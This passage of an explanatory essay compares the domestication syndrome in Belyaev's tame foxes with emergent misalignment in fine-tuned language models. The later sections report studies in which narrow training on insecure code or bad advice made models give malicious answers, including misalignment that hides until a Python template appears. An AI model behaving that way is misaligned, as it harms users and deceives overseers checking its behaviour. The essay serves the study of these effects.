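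The hormonal changes are better documented than many of the physical ones. Foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than ordinary Finnish farm foxes, before and after a person caught and restrained them. Hybrids had intermediate levels. Each group had only 8 to 19 animals. In Novosibirsk, where Belyaev's experiment continues, foxes from the tame line also had lower levels of cortisol and of ACTH, the hormone that triggers its release, when people handled them (both results are in the review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*). These results are less surprising than a change in coat color, since a fox that is less afraid of people should produce less stress hormone when a person handles it.

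### The neural crest hypothesis

In 2014, Wilkins and colleagues proposed a single developmental cause for the whole syndrome. As *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* explains, they assume that every successful domestication involved selection for reduced aggression over many generations. They argue that this selection acts on genes for the neural crest, a group of cells that form along the back of the early embryo and then migrate through the body.

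Neural crest cells produce pigment cells, the inner part of the adrenal glands, much of the nervous system outside the brain and spinal cord, and bone and connective tissue in the front of the head. If selection for tameness favored embryos with slightly fewer of these cells, the adults might have weaker stress responses, smaller jaws, and white patches where too few pigment cells arrived. This would be developmental pleiotropy, because one change early in the embryo would affect several tissues.

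Cortisol doesn't fit this account neatly, because the outer part of the adrenal glands, which makes it, doesn't develop from neural crest cells. A neural crest deficit could therefore lower cortisol only indirectly.

The neural crest hypothesis also fits other species poorly. According to *The taming of the neural crest*, dogs have the full syndrome, but most domesticated mammals have only some of its features. If the features had a single cause, they should appear together more often, though different genes might each affect only some of the tissues that the neural crest forms. In *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) reject it as a unified explanation of domestication. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes instead that domestication causes the shared traits by disrupting how animals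 reproduce.

### Were the foxes already different?

A more basic objection is that there may be much less to explain. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where captive breeding began in the late nineteenth century. The breeders there selected for coat color and probably, without intending to, for docility, since calm foxes were easier to breed. A 1922 photograph shows a promoter of the fur trade holding one of his foxes in his arms, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers, also points to a Canadian origin for all 24 foxes tested from the Russian experiment.

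Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appeared or quickly became more common when selection for tameness began, is significantly more common in the selected population, and is more likely in tamer individuals within that population. They found these figures for the foxes:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | First known appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Prince Edward Island |
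| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Prince Edward Island |
| Longer breeding season | 16% | Not given | Prince Edward Island |
| Earlier sexual maturity | About a month earlier | | Russian experiment |

The famous floppy ears were very rare in both groups. The frequency of white patches and curled tails differed much more between the groups, but the original reports give no test of statistical significance. There were no data on whether tamer foxes were more likely to have any of the traits in the table.

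The foxes' Canadian origin rules out the popular story that the experiment turned wild foxes into tame, spotted ones in ten generations, but not a correlated response. Selection usually works on variation that already exists, as it did when Sabarís and colleagues selected fruit flies for extra wing veins. White patches could have been present in Canada and still have become more common in Russia because of selection for tameness.

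At least four explanations could account for the difference in white patches:

- **Pleiotropy:** the same variants affect both tameness and pigment.
- **Linkage:** different variants affect the two traits but lie close together on a chromosome.
- **Drift:** the variants for white patches became more common by chance.
- **Prior selection:** Canadian breeders had selected for appearance and behavior in the same families, so the founders carried both kinds of variant together.

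A rough calculation shows that drift is a serious possibility. Suppose a fox has white patches only if it inherits two copies of one variant. Then 1% of foxes have patches when the variant's frequency is 10%, and 12% do when it is 35%. In a population with 30 breeding males and 100 breeding females, chance typically moves a variant that starts at 10% by about 13 percentage points over 40 generations. Two such populations would typically differ by about 19 points, so the 25-point gap between 10% and 35% would not be remarkable. This is only an indication, because bringing in foxes from other farms would have reduced drift, and several genes may affect the patches.

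Crossing the tame foxes with unselected ones, then breeding the hybrids with each other, would better distinguish these explanations. If drift had caused the difference, tame grandchildren would be no more likely than the others to have white patches. If pleiotropy had caused it, tameness and white patches would stay together. Close linkage would also keep them together at first, but further generations of crossing would gradually separate them.

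Selecting foxes for aggression offers another test of whether tameness and a physical trait share genes. If they do, the trait should change in the opposite direction from its change under selection for tameness. White patches are poorly suited to this test because their frequency could hardly fall below 1%. Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues (2023), in *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis*, compared gene activity in the brains of tame and aggressive foxes.

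### Replies and newer evidence

In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but consider the three criteria too strict. They would define the syndrome by shared traits, whatever their cause, and they see abundant evidence for shared changes in behavior, body size, brain size and color. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson respond that many of the comparisons used as evidence are invalid. For example, some studies compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. Relative to skull size, the brains of average-sized dogs are not significantly smaller than those of modern wolves. Lord and colleagues also cite a large study of dogs in which behavior and body shape did not vary together as the syndrome predicts.

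Wright's definition is useful for describing domesticated animals, but it can't show that selection for tameness caused the other traits. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, and Trut and colleagues at the Russian institute also objected. In their *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al.*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson called the syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needs evidence.

Researchers have partly repeated the experiment in rats, which changed in behavior, physiology and brain chemistry after selection for tameness. A second species is valuable because drift is unlikely to change the same traits twice. But the reported changes do not include white patches or floppy ears. Lord and colleagues add that the rats had been living close to people, so they were not a fully wild starting population either. Belyaev also tried the experiment with wild river otters, but he gave up because few bred in captivity.

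Newer genetic work has focused on the foxes' ancestry. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied genetic diversity in farm-bred foxes and concluded that differences within and between farms must be interpreted alongside the historical record. Their conclusion supports looking for effects of ancestry and drift before attributing a difference to tameness. The study doesn't show whether the genetic variants for tameness also affect the coat.

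### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues introduced the term emergent misalignment in 2025 for the effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code. Each request came with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When they then asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, some of its answers were malicious.

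They also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the standard test. Fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it, even when the code was insecure. The misalignment seemed to depend on the answers harming the user.

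A later test found some misalignment in the second control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave the test questions a classroom setting like the one in the training data. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received scores for its own answers instead of bad examples written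 by another model.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They scored each model by dividing the increase in its misbehavior rate by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% after would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Twelve of the datasets had benign versions with the same prompts, and training on these produced almost no misbehavior.

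Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the training method left an important part of it unchanged. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

A single score may not show which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that scored the same on the eight questions most studies use, the largest difference on any one behavior had a median of 0.28. Most of the largest differences were in deception.

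### Shared features inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active on the test questions after the bad training, then artificially changed the activity of each. Ten had an especially strong effect. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

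Their explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A feature for a malicious character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss on the new training examples. Strengthening it also makes other malicious answers more likely, although the new examples contain none of them.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead of shared features. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model's internal state in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

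They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the same parts contribute to misalignment in all three copies, although the test used only nine questions. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other parts contribute too. All three copies also started from the same model and learned from advice in a similar format.

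Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad data shared nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for data in similar formats, but not between advice and code. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the medical and financial directions scored 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions scored −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised them to 15.3%.

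Li and colleagues therefore doubt that the training gives a model a general evil persona. They found that the fine-tuned models misbehaved more on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and misbehavior was −0.73. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The correlations were measured at the layer where they were strongest. They also used averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so misbehavior on individual questions is harder to predict.

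The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the persona depends on context. A model may have features for malicious characters that training connects most strongly to situations like the training examples. This also fits the equation for a gradient step, in which training on one input changes the output for another to the extent that both outputs depend on the same weights.

### Can training avoid or reverse the spread?

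Broad misalignment is difficult to avoid because it seems to be an easy way for a model to learn the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that models with a lower loss on the bad data usually became more broadly misaligned. They tried several schedules for changing the step size during training, but none taught the narrow task equally well with substantially less broad misalignment. However, the choice of examples makes a large difference. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%.

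Blocking the internal features involved in misalignment also works only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized changes in selected features during training, which suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data. With further passes, misalignment eventually returned despite the penalty, apparently because gradient descent can produce the same behavior in other ways.

Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after the insecure-code training and trained it on secure code for only 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code, the habit that had caused the misalignment, than the secure-code training did.

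Later results cast doubt on this recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on good and bad financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and training on bad advice could misalign the model again. The model may have been responding partly to answer length rather than to whether the advice was good.

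Dubiński and colleagues found that good data can hide misalignment as well as reduce it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when told to put its answers in a Python template. When they instead trained the model on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code, the rate with the template was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

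### How far the comparison goes

In both cases, the proposed explanation is that a narrow change affects several traits because they depend on the same underlying part. For the foxes, that part would be a group of embryonic cells or the genes that control them. For the language models, it is a set of features learned from text before the narrow training began.

Tameness and coat color are unrelated in meaning, and would change together only because of how a mammal's body develops. By contrast, a malicious or careless person might produce both insecure code and bad medical advice, and a model trained on human writing has many chances to learn that connection. To predict the side effects of breeding, researchers should therefore study development. To predict those of fine-tuning, they should study the model's earlier training data and the features it learned from that data.

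The evidence for side effects is also much stronger in language models than in foxes. Researchers can copy a model, train the copies on matched good and bad data, and replace individual parts to see what changes. Belyaev's successors have one main tame population with a complicated ancestry, and a generation of foxes takes a year. Foxes are harder to study, so the weaker evidence does not suggest that animals have fewer side effects.

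Neither the fox results nor the language model results can show whether a developmental encoding causes more side effects than direct weights. Nobody can breed a fox with a separate gene for each trait, and the language models had no counterpart that differed only in its encoding. Comparing the evolved and trained skull networks could not test this either, because both were CPPNs.

A partial test in language models would be fairly easy. Domingues, Haseeb, Zhang and their colleagues all fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and describes the change to each table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. In its simplest form, 2,000 numbers determine the changes to a million weights, and each number affects 1,000 of them. LoRA is therefore an indirect encoding of the change, though not a developmental one. Researchers could train the same model on the same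 bad advice, once with LoRA and once by adjusting every weight separately, and stop when both versions gave equally bad advice on the training subject. Any difference in their answers to unrelated questions would then be an effect of the encoding.
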